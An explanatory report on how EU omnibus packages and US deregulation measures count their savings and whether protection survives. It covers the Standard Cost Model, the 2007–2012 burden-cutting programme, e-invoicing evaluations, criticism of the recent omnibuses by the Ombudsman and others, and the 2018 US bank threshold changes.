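# The track record of simplification and deregulation packages in technology law

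## What simplification packages are and what they promise

A simplification package is a bundle of changes to existing laws that a government presents as a way to reduce the laws' cost to firms. In the European Union it is usually an omnibus, a single legislative act that amends several existing laws. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, also uses the word for a group of proposals in one policy area. It put forward twelve such packages between February 2025 and June 2026, on subjects ranging from farm subsidies to artificial intelligence. The United States pursues the same aim through acts of Congress, decisions by federal agencies to loosen their own rules, and a special procedure by which Congress cancels a rule outright. Sponsors in both places usually promise that firms will pay less and the public will lose no protection.

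### Simplification and deregulation

Simplification makes a rule easier to comply with without reducing the protection it gives. A small example is the declaration that employers have to file when they post workers to another EU country for a limited time. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a common online form in many languages, which it estimated in *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025) would cut the time per declaration by about 73%. Labour inspectors would still learn who is working where.

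Deregulation removes or weakens the protection itself, whatever a government calls it. Geiser (2025), in *Cutting Red Tape, Preserving Standards*, a policy brief from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, distinguishes it from simplification by whether the law's objective remains attainable after the change. In Geiser's example, abolishing car emission standards would be deregulation even if the EU formally kept its goal of net-zero emissions, because the instrument that cuts the emissions would be gone. Aligning the standards with overlapping rules while keeping the goal intact would be simplification. Geiser uses the term "deregulation in disguise" for cases where a government keeps the objective in name but weakens the rules until nobody can reach it, and this report counts those cases as deregulation.

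The distinction depends on what kind of cost a change removes. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual for its own officials, gives the example of an air-quality law that requires a factory to keep a register of its emissions and stay under a pollution limit. Keeping the register is an administrative burden, the cost of supplying information that a firm collects only because the law requires it. Installing new filters to stay under the limit is a substantive compliance cost, the cost of changing products or processes (the manual's term is "adjustment cost"). Cutting the administrative burden can in principle leave the air as clean as before, but cutting the compliance cost usually cannot, unless someone finds a cheaper filter.

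In practice, it is harder to separate cutting paperwork from cutting protection. An inspector may need the register to discover that the factory is over the limit, so a government that abolishes the register loses a means of enforcing the limit. Some laws also protect people through information alone, and nearly all the cost of such a law is the paperwork that provides the protection. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, for example, exists to give investors comparable figures on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions and the workforce. In its first omnibus the Commission proposed to release 80% of the companies covered, and Geiser concludes that this would in effect have kept the directive from achieving its purpose.

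### The European line, from 2007 to the omnibuses

The EU has pursued simplification for three decades. Pircher's *Rebalancing EU Regulation*, a critical history for the German social-democratic foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes a policy that in the early 1990s aimed for legal texts citizens could understand and by the late 1990s aimed to lower costs for business. Numerical targets followed in 2007, when the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2007)23* set out a joint goal for the EU and its member states of a 25% cut in administrative burden by 2012. The Commission later declared the goal met, based on its own estimates. A group of advisers led by the former Bavarian premier Edmund Stoiber supplied ideas. By Pircher's account, the group opposed a rule on food information because of an estimated €104 million a year in administrative costs, and four members from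 civil society dissented from its report.

REFIT, the Regulatory Fitness and Performance programme, followed in 2012. It replaced the single target with a rolling review of existing EU law for rules that cost too much or no longer worked. From 2015 a platform of national officials and representatives of outside interests sent it suggestions. Pircher reports that business associations supplied more than half of the members. Since 2022 the Commission has also applied "one in, one out", under which it offsets the cost of new legislation by cutting burdens elsewhere, normally in the same policy area.

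In March 2023 the European Commission pledged to cut reporting costs by 25%. In February 2025 it extended the target to all recurring administrative costs, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had put at roughly €150 billion for 2022. The Commission now aims to cut these costs by at least 25% for all firms, or €37.5 billion a year, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), by the end of its term in 2029. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* gives the date as 2030.

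The omnibuses are the main way to achieve this. The Commission forecasts that the twelve together will save €14 billion a year. Their status in November 2026 was as follows.

| Package | Proposed | Main changes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| I Sustainability | February 2025 | Postpones and narrows company reporting and supply-chain duties; frees most importers from the carbon border rules | In force |
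| II Investment | February 2025 | Simplifies reporting under EU investment funds | In force |
| III Farm policy | May 2025 | Reduces controls; simplifies payments to small farmers | In force |
| IV Small mid-caps | May 2025 | Extends small-firm reliefs to somewhat larger firms; drops paper formats; postpones battery supply-chain duties by two years | Battery postponement in force; provisional agreement on the rest |
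| V Defence | June 2025 | Speeds up permits and procurement | In force |
| VI Chemicals | July 2025 | Postpones start dates; eases requirements for chemical products | Postponement in force; provisional agreement on the rest |
| VII Digital | November 2025 | Amends laws on AI, data, privacy and cybersecurity | AI part in force since July 2026; the rest under negotiation |
| VIII Environment | December 2025 | Eases industrial emissions and waste rules; speeds up environmental assessments | Under negotiation |
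| IX Cars | December 2025 | Simplifies technical requirements and vehicle testing | Under negotiation |
| X Food and feed | December 2025 | Eases procedures for pesticides, biocides and feed additives | One regulation in force; the rest under negotiation |
| XI Taxation | June 2026 | Simplifies company tax rules | Under consultation |
| XII Energy labels | June 2026 | Simplifies energy and tyre labelling | Under negotiation |

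Postponements moved through this process much faster than substantive changes. According to the European Commission's dates, the delay to sustainability duties took seven weeks from proposal to adoption, while the companion directive that rewrote the duties took a year. The battery delay took eight weeks and the chemicals delay less than five months, but the substantive parts of both packages were still awaiting adoption in November 2026.

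### The American forms

Congress can loosen several laws in one statute, as it did for banks in 2018. In the newest example, which is outside technology law, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act is meant to speed up the approval of infrastructure, according to Arcand (*Trump Signs Major Anti-Red Tape Legislation Into Law*, 2026).

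Agencies can roll back rules without a vote in Congress. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order of January 2025, requires them to identify at least ten existing regulations for elimination for each new one. *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*, from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews rules for the president, counts 646 deregulatory actions against 5 significant regulatory ones. The 646 include deregulatory actions of every kind, significant or not, and only 218 of them changed the federal rulebook. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, compares significant actions on both sides for the first half of 2026 and counts 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory, or about two to one.

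The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress strike down one agency rule at a time. Both chambers pass a joint resolution of disapproval and the president signs it. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that the Senate needs only a simple majority to pass the resolution, while ordinary bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The resolution voids the whole rule, so Congress cannot use it to trim or postpone one. The agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

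Congress seldom used this power until recently. *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, lists 43 resolutions up to April 2026: one in 2001, 16 across 2017 and 2018, three in 2021, 22 in 2025 and one in 2026. Most of those in 2025 concerned land, energy and pollution, but Congress has also used the power on technology rules. It cancelled privacy rules for customers of broadband providers in April 2017 and a rule on federal supervision of large digital payment apps in May 2025. Congress can also use the procedure to tighten regulation, as it did in June 2021 when it cancelled a 2020 rule that had loosened methane limits for oil and gas.

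### The devices

Inside these legal forms the same few devices recur.

- Counting savings. Governments set a target and add up forecasts, usually with the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the cost of one filing by the number of filings. Counting changes no duty, but it influences which duties officials pick for cutting.
- Raising a threshold, meaning the size (assets, revenue, staff) above which a duty applies. The carbon border rules originally caught consignments worth as little as €150. The line now stands at 50 tonnes, which frees about 182,000 importers, or 90% of them.
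- Exempting a class of smaller firms from a particular duty, such as an audit or a disclosure.
- Postponing the start date. A stop-the-clock amendment moves the date on which duties apply and leaves their content unchanged. Grandfathering, a close relative, exempts products or firms that were on the market before a rule began to apply.
- Removing or narrowing the duties themselves, for example the duty to keep records of how a firm handles personal data.

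### Two claims

Supporters of these packages claim that changing or delaying a rule leaves protection intact and makes firms more competitive. Either claim could be true without the other, so the two need to be tested separately.

The protection claim has a serious argument behind it. People cannot follow rules they cannot understand, so clearer ones might protect better. *The Politics of Simplifying an Elephant* (Pietras, 2026), written for the centre-right Martens Centre, reports that the average EU act grew from about 4,500 words under the Prodi Commission (1999–2004) to about 8,600 under the first von der Leyen Commission (2019–2024). It also cites research that links the complexity of directives to the number of infringement procedures, the Commission's legal actions against member states. That evidence is suggestive, but it concerns how governments carry out EU law, not how firms behave.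 The argument for thresholds is that burdens should be proportionate. Monitoring emissions for the carbon border rules costs an estimated €10,200 a year per foreign installation, which is trivial for a large importer but can be prohibitive for a small one. If small importers bring in little of the carbon, a rule that exempts them still covers most of it. The argument for postponement is that the duties stay in law, so full protection still comes, but later. American officials make a similar promise about repeals, which OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* describes as "protecting health and safety while eliminating unnecessary costs".

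The main objection to these packages is that their sponsors count the savings but do not measure the effect on protection. Geiser recounts that the first omnibus had a staff working document instead of an impact assessment, the forecast of costs and benefits that normally precedes a proposal's adoption, and that the EU Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Pircher notes that the Commission's 2022 burden survey listed €33 million in costs of protecting workers from asbestos as a regulatory burden, while estimates of what asbestos-related lung cancers cost the EU run from €35 billion to €76 billion. The two sums are not directly comparable, since the rule would prevent only some of those cancers, but a survey that records only costs cannot show whether the rule was worth having. Pircher also points out that SMEs make up 99.8% of EU companies, so relief for "small firms" reaches nearly every firm. How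 much protection is lost depends on how much of the risky activity those firms carry out, which a count of companies does not show.

The competitiveness claim starts from what businesses report. In a survey that Geiser cites, 61% of European firms called regulation a barrier to investment. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi named the accumulation of rules as one cause of weak European growth. The White House made the same argument about American rules in Executive Order 14192 (2025). Compliance costs that do not shrink with firm size weigh most on small firms and can keep new rivals out. EU leaders also link competitiveness to protection. In a speech reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis argued that a more competitive economy helps the EU reach its green, digital and social objectives.

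One difficulty is that the direct savings would be small. Eurostat's €150 billion is about 0.9% of EU output, so a full cut of a quarter would save a little over 0.2%. A larger gain would have to come indirectly, through investment, innovation or new firms. Pircher mainly disputes the diagnosis. OECD indicators rate EU product markets as about as liberal as those of other advanced economies, which suggests to her that underinvestment and fragmented markets matter more than regulation. Geiser adds that predictable law is itself a competitive asset, and that rewriting rules halfway through their introduction penalises the firms that prepared early.

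The promises of large savings and unchanged protection also conflict. Cutting paperwork can leave protection unchanged, but it saves little. Large savings come from substantive compliance costs, which a firm avoids by not making the changes the rule was meant to bring about.

### Cost, compliance and harm

Testing the claims requires tracking what firms spent, whether they complied with the law, and whether the people it was meant to protect suffered harm. Each outcome needs to be compared with what would have happened without the change.

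Abolishing a legal duty saves firms little if they would do the work anyway, as most businesses would with keeping accounts. Compliance can appear to improve even if conduct worsens, because a firm cannot breach a duty that no longer applies to it. Harm is the hardest of the three to measure because it is often rare, slow to appear and has many causes, and a government that removes a reporting duty may also remove the record of the harm.

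Much of the argument over delay depends on what the delay is compared with. The right comparison for measuring its effect is the timetable already in law. Postponing the duties removes whatever protection they would have given in the meantime. A comparison with the day before the postponement misses this loss because the duties had not yet begun.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a reform, so they look for a similar group that the reform did not touch. In a difference-in-differences study, they subtract the change in that group from the change in the affected group. Suppose a reform frees firms with fewer than 500 staff from a security audit, and data breaches per hundred such firms rise from 4 to 7, while among slightly larger firms they rise from 4 to 6. The estimated effect is (7 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 1 extra breach per hundred firms, not 3. The method works only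 if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform, which researchers check by comparing their trends before it. A real example in the European Commission's manual is an EU directive on airport charges, which applies mainly to airports with more than 5 million passengers a year, so smaller airports can serve as the comparison.

Thresholds and exemptions create comparison groups because they separate similar firms. A stop-the-clock amendment that postpones a duty for everyone on the same day leaves no unaffected group within the jurisdiction. Researchers must then compare firms that the rule would have affected heavily with firms it would barely have affected, or look to another jurisdiction, and both comparisons rest on stronger assumptions.

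## How savings are counted and how much of them arrives

The savings governments announce for simplification packages are nearly always forecasts, usually made with the Standard Cost Model. Governments seldom go back to measure what firms saved. The EU did go back for the largest item in its first programme of paperwork cuts, which ran from 2007 to 2012. It had forecast that this item would save €18.8 billion a year, and evaluators later credited the reform with about €540 million in 2017, though the two figures measure different things.

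### The Standard Cost Model

The model originated in the Netherlands. Analysts apply it to one duty at a time, in two steps:

- Administrative cost = hourly cost × hours per filing × number of firms × filings per year
- Administrative burden = administrative cost − cost of the work that firms would do anyway

Suppose a law requires 20,000 firms to report their energy use to an agency four times a year. Each report takes a clerk three hours, at €40 an hour including overheads, so the administrative cost is 20,000 × 4 × 3 × €40 = €9.6 million a year. Firms would spend one of those three hours tracking their energy bills anyway, so the administrative burden, the part of the cost due to the law, is €6.4 million. If the government cuts the requirement to one report a year, the burden falls to €1.6 million and ministers can announce a saving of €4.8 million.

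Small errors in the inputs can change the result a great deal. If a report actually takes two hours, the burden is €3.2 million, half the first estimate, because firms would spend one of those hours anyway. Analysts also normally count every firm the law covers, which assumes that all of them comply. If half the firms never file, the true saving is half the announced one. The saving is smaller still if a yearly report takes longer to prepare than a quarterly one, which seems likely.

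The formula does not count a rule's benefits. The University of Helsinki's *Flawed impact metrics jeopardize EU deregulation plans, study finds* summarises research on the model by Ylönen and Erkkilä and notes that the World Bank's own evaluators criticised the model in 2015 because it "ignores any benefits of regulation". The formula also leaves out substantive compliance costs. ACTAL, NKR, Regelrådet and RPC, which advise the Dutch, German, Swedish and British governments on regulation, reported in *The End of the Commission's Action Programme for Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2011) that paperwork was only a small part of what regulation cost firms in their countries. These omissions matter more if a government uses the total to judge whether its policy has worked than if it uses the model only to find the most expensive forms.

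### The 2007 baseline

The Commission needed a baseline for the target of cutting paperwork by 25%, so it hired three consultancies, Capgemini, Deloitte and Rambøll Management, to estimate the cost of EU information duties in 13 policy areas, from VAT to food safety. *Cutting Red Tape in Europe* (2014), by the High Level Group on Administrative Burdens, a panel of advisers under Edmund Stoiber, describes their method. The consultants first listed the information duties in 42 EU laws. They measured about 20% of these duties in interviews and workshops with businesses, and experts estimated the other 80%. For each policy area, they collected data in six member states and added existing measurements from the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They then extrapolated the results to the remaining 17 countries.

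Administrative costs totalled about €124 billion a year. The consultants classed €102 billion of this as burden and the other €22 billion as the cost of work that firms would do even if the law did not require it. The Commission nevertheless treated the full €123.8 billion as the burden it would cut by a quarter.

Neither the consultants nor the European Commission regarded the figure as precise. The consultants warned that reliable data were limited. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote to its *Action Programme for Reducing Administrative Burdens in the EU Final Report* (2012) that the model "does not aim at producing statistically valid results" and instead offers expert estimates for tracking progress in relative terms. The programme did include more than 3,000 interviews with businesses.

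The baseline was a useful guide to where the paperwork lay. Ten duties accounted for more than 77% of the total, and VAT and customs law alone for 70%. Environmental law made up less than 1%, though businesses thought its share was much higher. More generally, the consultants found that how much a duty irritated firms often had little to do with what it cost them. They also traced an estimated 32% of the burden to the member states. Most of that came from inefficient national procedures, and the rest from national requirements that went beyond EU law (gold-plating).

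### What the 2012 total contained

In December 2012 the Commission declared that it had met the target and forecast that the programme could add 1.4% to EU output. The EU had adopted measures worth €30.8 billion a year, or 24.9% of the baseline. One change to the VAT rules on electronic invoices accounted for €18.8 billion of this. Without it, the cut would have been just under 10%.

A measure counted as adopted once the EU had passed it, whether or not any firm had saved money. Many of the measures still needed national legislation. The Commission's estimates were also maximum figures that assumed no member state would add its own requirements. The total included €2.4 billion from a modernised customs code that did not yet apply. It also included almost €3.5 billion from allowing member states to exempt very small firms from EU accounting rules, although some governments did not use the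 exemption fully.

The High Level Group followed up eight of the measures in 2014, when the adopted total had risen to €33.4 billion. It found that many governments had never measured what their firms saved. Where figures existed, they fell well short of the forecasts. In one case the Commission had counted savings of €114.7 million a year from abolishing a duty to notify transport tariffs. Member states had never put that duty into practice and hauliers had never followed it, so abolishing it made no significant difference.

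The group's own table also shows savings in public procurement law that exceed the burden they were meant to reduce. The baseline put that burden at €216.3 million, and the adopted measures were expected to cut it by €216.6 million, or 100.14%. The two figures probably came from separate estimates that nobody reconciled.

The target was also for gross savings. The programme counted some increases within the 13 areas, such as new rules on food information, but did not subtract the cost of all new EU legislation from the savings. ACTAL, NKR, Regelrådet and RPC therefore concluded in 2011 that it was unclear whether the overall burden had fallen. They still credited the programme with raising awareness of the problem, and thought a numerical target helped because it let outsiders monitor progress.

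### E-invoicing: the forecast and the outcome

Before 2013, EU law gave member states a wide choice of rules on electronic invoices, and some required particular technologies to prove that an invoice was genuine. A 2010 directive required tax authorities, from January 2013, to treat paper and electronic invoices alike and let each business choose how to show that an invoice was authentic and unaltered. An electronic invoice can be structured (a data file that the customer's software reads automatically) or unstructured, such as a PDF attached to an email. The savings forecast assumed that firms would use structured invoices, but the directive mainly encouraged them to send PDFs.

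The consultants had started from a single duty, keeping VAT books in enough detail for tax inspectors. They estimated its administrative cost at about €35 billion a year and the burden at about €27 billion. They reasoned that automated bookkeeping would remove about half the cost if every company switched to invoices that software could process. Half of €35 billion is roughly €18 billion, so the forecast appears to include savings on bookkeeping that firms would do even if the law didn't require it. The Standard Cost Model should exclude those savings.

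The directive required the Commission to report on whether the burden had fallen, so the Commission ordered an ex post evaluation from outside researchers, Giannotti, Luchetta and Poniatowski (2019), *Study on the evaluation of invoicing rules of Directive 2006/112/EC*. They surveyed businesses, conducted interviews in seven member states and extrapolated to the whole EU. To separate the directive's effect from the general move to electronic invoices, they compared countries where it had changed national rules to different degrees. The directive raised the use of electronic invoices by 30% in countries that had to loosen their requirements substantially, and by 15% in those that loosened them moderately. They then multiplied the number of additional electronic invoices by the saving on each. A firm that sends a PDF instead of a letter saves about €3.2 per invoice in staff time, postage and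 printing.

Giannotti and colleagues estimate that e-invoicing saved €920 million over 2015–2017, including about €540 million in 2017. Other simplifications brought the directive's total for the three years to €1.1 billion. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2020), which summarises their work, instead gives €540 million as the 2017 saving for the whole directive and about €500 million for sending electronic invoices. By either account, the saving in 2017 was about 3% of the forecast.

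That comparison is too harsh on the forecast. The consultants estimated the most that firms could save if all of them switched to structured invoices, without saying when that would happen. The evaluators estimated what one directive had caused by 2017, while use of electronic invoices was still growing. The two calculations also covered different work. Most of the forecast saving was in bookkeeping, but a clerk who receives a PDF usually has to enter the data by hand, just as with a paper invoice. The evaluators found that receiving electronic invoices saved only €3.4 million in 2017, all of it at larger firms that used text-recognition software.

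The potential savings may have been real. EU firms issued about 18 billion invoices in 2017 and sent about 13 billion of them on paper. At €3.2 each, a complete switch to PDF would save roughly €40 billion a year, although the average paper invoice may cost less to send than that figure implies. The Commission's mistake was to count all of these savings as an effect of the directive, which removed an obstacle but did not require any firm to switch. The evaluators found that firms switched mostly because a large customer or supplier required it or because a government accepted only electronic invoices, and some of that change would have come without the directive. Many small firms saw little reason to switch because invoicing cost them little. The Commission estimated the average saving for small and medium-sized firms at about €110 over four years.

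Governments made the same mistake when they reported their results. By 2014 Germany had reported realised savings from the directive of €4.05 billion a year, more than seven times what the evaluators later found for the entire EU in 2017.

The VAT invoicing directive supports the claim that simplification can leave protection intact. The evaluators found no considerable change in the number or length of VAT audits, the irregularities that inspectors detected, or the gap between the VAT due and the VAT collected. Tax authorities also reported little or no extra cost. The directive made invoicing cheaper, saving about half a billion euros a year in an economy with roughly €124 billion of measured paperwork costs.

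### The VAT one-stop shop

The second-largest VAT saving in the programme failed for a different reason. A business that sells to consumers in several member states may owe VAT in each of them. A one-stop shop lets it file one declaration and make one payment through a single portal, which passes the money to the countries concerned. The Commission proposed such a system in 2004, along with higher thresholds for small firms and for distance sales, and forecast savings of €4.4 billion a year.

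The Council, where national governments vote on tax law, did not agree to the Commission's 2004 proposal for a one-stop shop for VAT. The Commission's 2012 report still listed the proposal's €4.4 billion as savings to come, almost two-thirds of the €6.8 billion awaiting adoption. Governments accepted only a smaller version, the mini one-stop shop, which opened in January 2015 for sellers of telecoms, broadcasting and electronic services. It extended a scheme that sellers from outside the EU had used since 2003. The Commission withdrew the original proposal in May 2014.

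The programme therefore did not deliver the forecast savings. It also did not show whether the full system would have improved tax compliance. There was more reason to expect an effect here than from e-invoicing, since sending a PDF does not change the tax a firm owes or its reasons to pay it. A small trader who must register separately in several countries may decide not to register at all, and a single portal removes much of that temptation. A broader one-stop shop, which also covers goods sold online to consumers in other member states, opened in July 2021, seventeen years after the first proposal.

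The two VAT measures went wrong at different stages. The e-invoicing law passed, but most firms did not respond as the consultants had assumed, while the one-stop shop stalled because governments would not pass the law. Estimates made before adoption need to allow for both problems, which the Commission's totals did not.

### The savings claimed since 2025

The European Commission counts savings in much the same way under its current programme. It claims more than €22 billion a year in net savings from measures proposed between January 2025 and July 2026, plus €5.6 billion in one-off savings. The annual figure is 59% of the €37.5 billion target. In August 2026, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis gave a lower figure of more than €18 billion in an answer to a parliamentary question, as Bonini (2026) reports in *Simplification*. His figure covered only companies, while the Commission has said that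 the target also includes savings for citizens and public administrations, which may explain part of the difference.

The Commission writes on its website that the proposals "have resulted in" savings, but Dombrovskis's wording, that they "will translate into" savings, is the accurate one. The twelve omnibuses account for about €14 billion of the total. The Commission's estimates for the individual packages can be sorted by how far each package had progressed by late November 2026.

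| Stage | Packages | Forecast saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Sustainability, investment, farm policy, defence | €8.2 billion |
| Partly in force | Small mid-caps, chemicals, digital, food and feed | €2.8 billion |
| Not yet adopted | Environment, cars, taxation, energy labels | €3.0 billion |

The €8.2 billion is a forecast of savings from the packages as the Commission proposed them, before Parliament and the Council amended them, and nobody has yet measured what firms saved.

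The sustainability package accounts for €5.7 billion, about 40% of the omnibus total. Much of that comes from reporting and supply-chain duties that most of the companies concerned had not yet begun to carry out. Metsola and Sass (2025), of the Confederation of Finnish Industries, calculated in *Commission's billion-euro savings melt away in new legislation* that two-thirds of the savings claimed by October 2025 came from rules that the Commission itself had proposed in its previous term. They compared this to a town that raises waste fees, partly reverses the increase and then announces a saving for residents.

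The Commission's savings total includes costs that firms had not yet paid. It can justify counting them because the duties were already law and firms would have had to pay for them. By the same reasoning, it should also count the benefits that investors, workers or neighbours would have received from those duties, but the total leaves them out.

The €150 billion starting figure, which the Commission credits to Eurostat, is also in dispute. Ylönen found the Commission's references to it worryingly vague and concluded that it appeared to come from Standard Cost Model calculations made in the early 2000s. If he is right, the 25% target is based on estimates that predate the financial crisis and most of the EU's digital and sustainability laws. Ylönen and Erkkilä also found that the Commission relaxed its standards for interviews and data collection in the 2010s, making the model less reliable.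 Ylönen notes that in 2012, after its first attempt, the Commission said it did not believe global targets for managing the stock of legislation would produce the desired results.

Businesses also face costs from new laws. Metsola and Sass cite estimates from Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, that proposals under negotiation or being put into effect would cost companies €71–86 billion a year, plus €63–70 billion in one-off costs. They compare this with the €8.6 billion of savings that the Commission was then claiming. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Danish estimates cover costs to companies in general, while the Commission counts administrative costs and describes its total as net of new ones. Some of the proposals may also never pass, or may pass in a cheaper form. Still, a firm whose total costs rise will not notice that its paperwork has fallen, and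 the watchdogs had raised the same objection to the first programme in 2011.

### The evidence behind the omnibuses

For the first programme, the Commission at least had consultants estimate what many of the existing laws cost firms, partly from interviews with businesses. The evidence behind the omnibuses is thinner. The Commission proposed the first six packages, which amend more than 50 EU laws, between February and July 2025. RegWatchEurope, a network of independent bodies that scrutinise regulation in eight European countries, reports in *The omnibus for simplification process* that the Commission prepared no impact assessment for any of them.

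The proposals usually came with a fact sheet or a staff working document. These documents set out the case for cutting costs and calculated the savings, but they lacked much of what an impact assessment normally contains. RegWatchEurope judged the evidence for the savings to be relatively weak. It found no staff working document for either the investment package or the small mid-cap package. The Commission's website now lists documents for both, although it gives the same document number for parts of four different packages.

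RegWatchEurope studied the process in seven countries and found only one national impact assessment, in Denmark, which covered two of the three laws in the sustainability package. Officials told the network that negotiations in the Council sometimes began within days of a proposal and that governments usually reached a common position after six to eight meetings. They attributed the speed partly to the Council's new working group for simplification, which lacked some of the relevant specialists. Some felt that governments had spent more time on formalities, such as deciding which ministry should coordinate, than on analysing the proposals.

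The Commission's consultation was also uneven. It often held general meetings on how EU law was working instead of asking about the proposals themselves, and the officials thought business was overrepresented at these meetings. Some proposals surprised national experts, particularly proposals to change laws that the Commission was already reviewing or had recently revised.

RegWatchEurope's criticism carries weight because its members want the policy to succeed. They exist to reduce unnecessary burdens, and the officials they interviewed welcomed most of the individual proposals. The network also questions the promise of unchanged protection. If the goals of all these laws remain intact, as the Commission maintains, then the duties it is removing were unnecessary, and it should explain how so many of them became law. Removing any that were necessary will reduce protection. Without an impact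 assessment, it is difficult to tell which duties were necessary.

The sustainability package also led to a formal finding against the Commission. In April 2025 several organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She examined the case together with two others, on farm policy and migration, in which the Commission had also cited urgency. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), she found that shortcomings in how the Commission had applied its own procedures to these proposals together amounted to maladministration.

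According to RegWatchEurope's summary, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had relied in the omnibus case on impact assessments that were several years old and written for earlier initiatives. It had not assessed effects other than the burden on business, such as those on the environment. It had also interpreted urgency broadly without sufficient justification. Commission departments normally have at least ten working days to comment on one another's drafts, but for this package they had 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening.

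The short deadline may have affected the substance. The Brussels think tank CEPS had studied the package for the European Parliament. According to its paper *The European Commission is neglecting evidence-based law-making* (2026), when CEPS researchers presented this work, the Commission replied that the three laws at issue did not really require firms to report the same information twice. The reply astonished CEPS, which regarded duplicate reporting as the strongest justification for the proposal. CEPS suspects that, with so little time to comment, one part of the Commission did not know what another part knew well.

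During the inquiry, the Commission's representatives said that the guidelines allow it to skip an impact assessment when a matter is urgent, and pointed to the difficult economic situation. In its formal reply, the Commission added that its better regulation framework is "not legally binding" and that it must apply the procedures proportionately. The urgency argument has some force, since companies were about to spend money on duties that the Commission intended to change. But it supports postponing the sustainability duties better than it supports the directive that rewrote them, which took a year to adopt. CEPS reports that the Ombudsman firmly rejected the idea that the guidelines are optional.

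The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed all three cases in June 2026 on the ground that no further inquiries were justified. It imposed no sanction, because the Ombudsman has no power to do so. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation and one of the complainants, said it would watch the coming revision of the guidelines and press the Commission to turn its promises into concrete safeguards. The finding concerns procedure, and shows only that the Commission had not looked closely enough to know whether the savings are wrong or protection has fallen.

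RegWatchEurope recommends that the EU check each omnibus as soon as it has passed, agree on indicators for tracking its effects, and later conduct a full evaluation covering business, the environment and society. The full evaluation may not appear for years. The Commission evaluated the e-invoicing rules because the directive required it, and published the result in February 2020, seven years after the rules began to apply. The directive that rewrote the sustainability duties has been in force since March 2026, so at the same pace its evaluation would appear in 2033, four years after the Commission's deadline for meeting its €37.5 billion target.

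## Raising size thresholds: the 2018 US bank law and the failures of 2023

The EU's omnibuses are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects, but there is an older case in American banking. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which also supervises banks, rewrote its own rules to match. Silicon Valley Bank grew rapidly through the size range where these changes had loosened the rules, and in March 2023 it collapsed within two days of announcing a loss. The Fed then published supervisory files that it normally keeps confidential, along with an estimate of how the bank would have fared under the old rules.

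### What stricter supervision required

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Fed to impose extra duties on bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These duties included capital planning, stress tests, risk management, limits on exposure to any one counterparty, and liquidity requirements (Simpson Thacher, 2019).

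Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators measure it against the bank's assets, giving riskier assets more weight, and a bank in Silicon Valley Bank's position needed common equity of at least 7% of its weighted assets. Part of the dispute about Silicon Valley Bank's failure concerns losses on bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4%. The largest banks must deduct such losses from their capital if the bonds are classed as available for sale, but smaller banks may choose not to.

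In a supervisory stress test, the Fed estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result determines how large a capital buffer the bank must hold. Under the old rules, banks also had to run their own tests twice a year, including scenarios built around their particular weaknesses.

Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back at once. The main measure is:

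- Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio must be at least 100%, so a bank that could lose $80 billion in a bad month needs at least $80 billion in cash, Treasury bonds and similar assets. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, applies the same idea over a year. Banks must also run internal liquidity stress tests. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, by the pseudonymous bankregblog, explains that these tests cover periods from one night to one year, and that the 30-day result determines the buffer of liquid assets the bank must hold.

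Most of these duties impose substantive compliance costs, because a bank earns less on Treasury bonds than on loans. Releasing a bank from these duties therefore removes protection.

### Who had to comply after 2019

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 let the Fed keep some of the stricter standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Fed did so in a lighter form in its 2019 tailoring rule, which sorted large banks into four categories. The top two appear in Mondaq's *FRB Finalizes Framework for Applying Prudential Standards to Large Banks*.

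- Category I contains the global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. They kept the strictest rules.
- Category II contains banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity.
- Category III contains other banks with at least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain riskier activities.
- Category IV contains the remaining banks with at least $100 billion, and has the lightest rules.

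*Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019), a companion rule published in the Federal Register by the Fed and two other regulators, applied the same categories to capital and liquidity requirements. The full liquidity coverage ratio had previously applied to any bank with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the regulators dropped the $10 billion test. A Category IV bank was now subject to the ratio only if it relied on at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, and then it had to cover only 70% of its estimated outflows.

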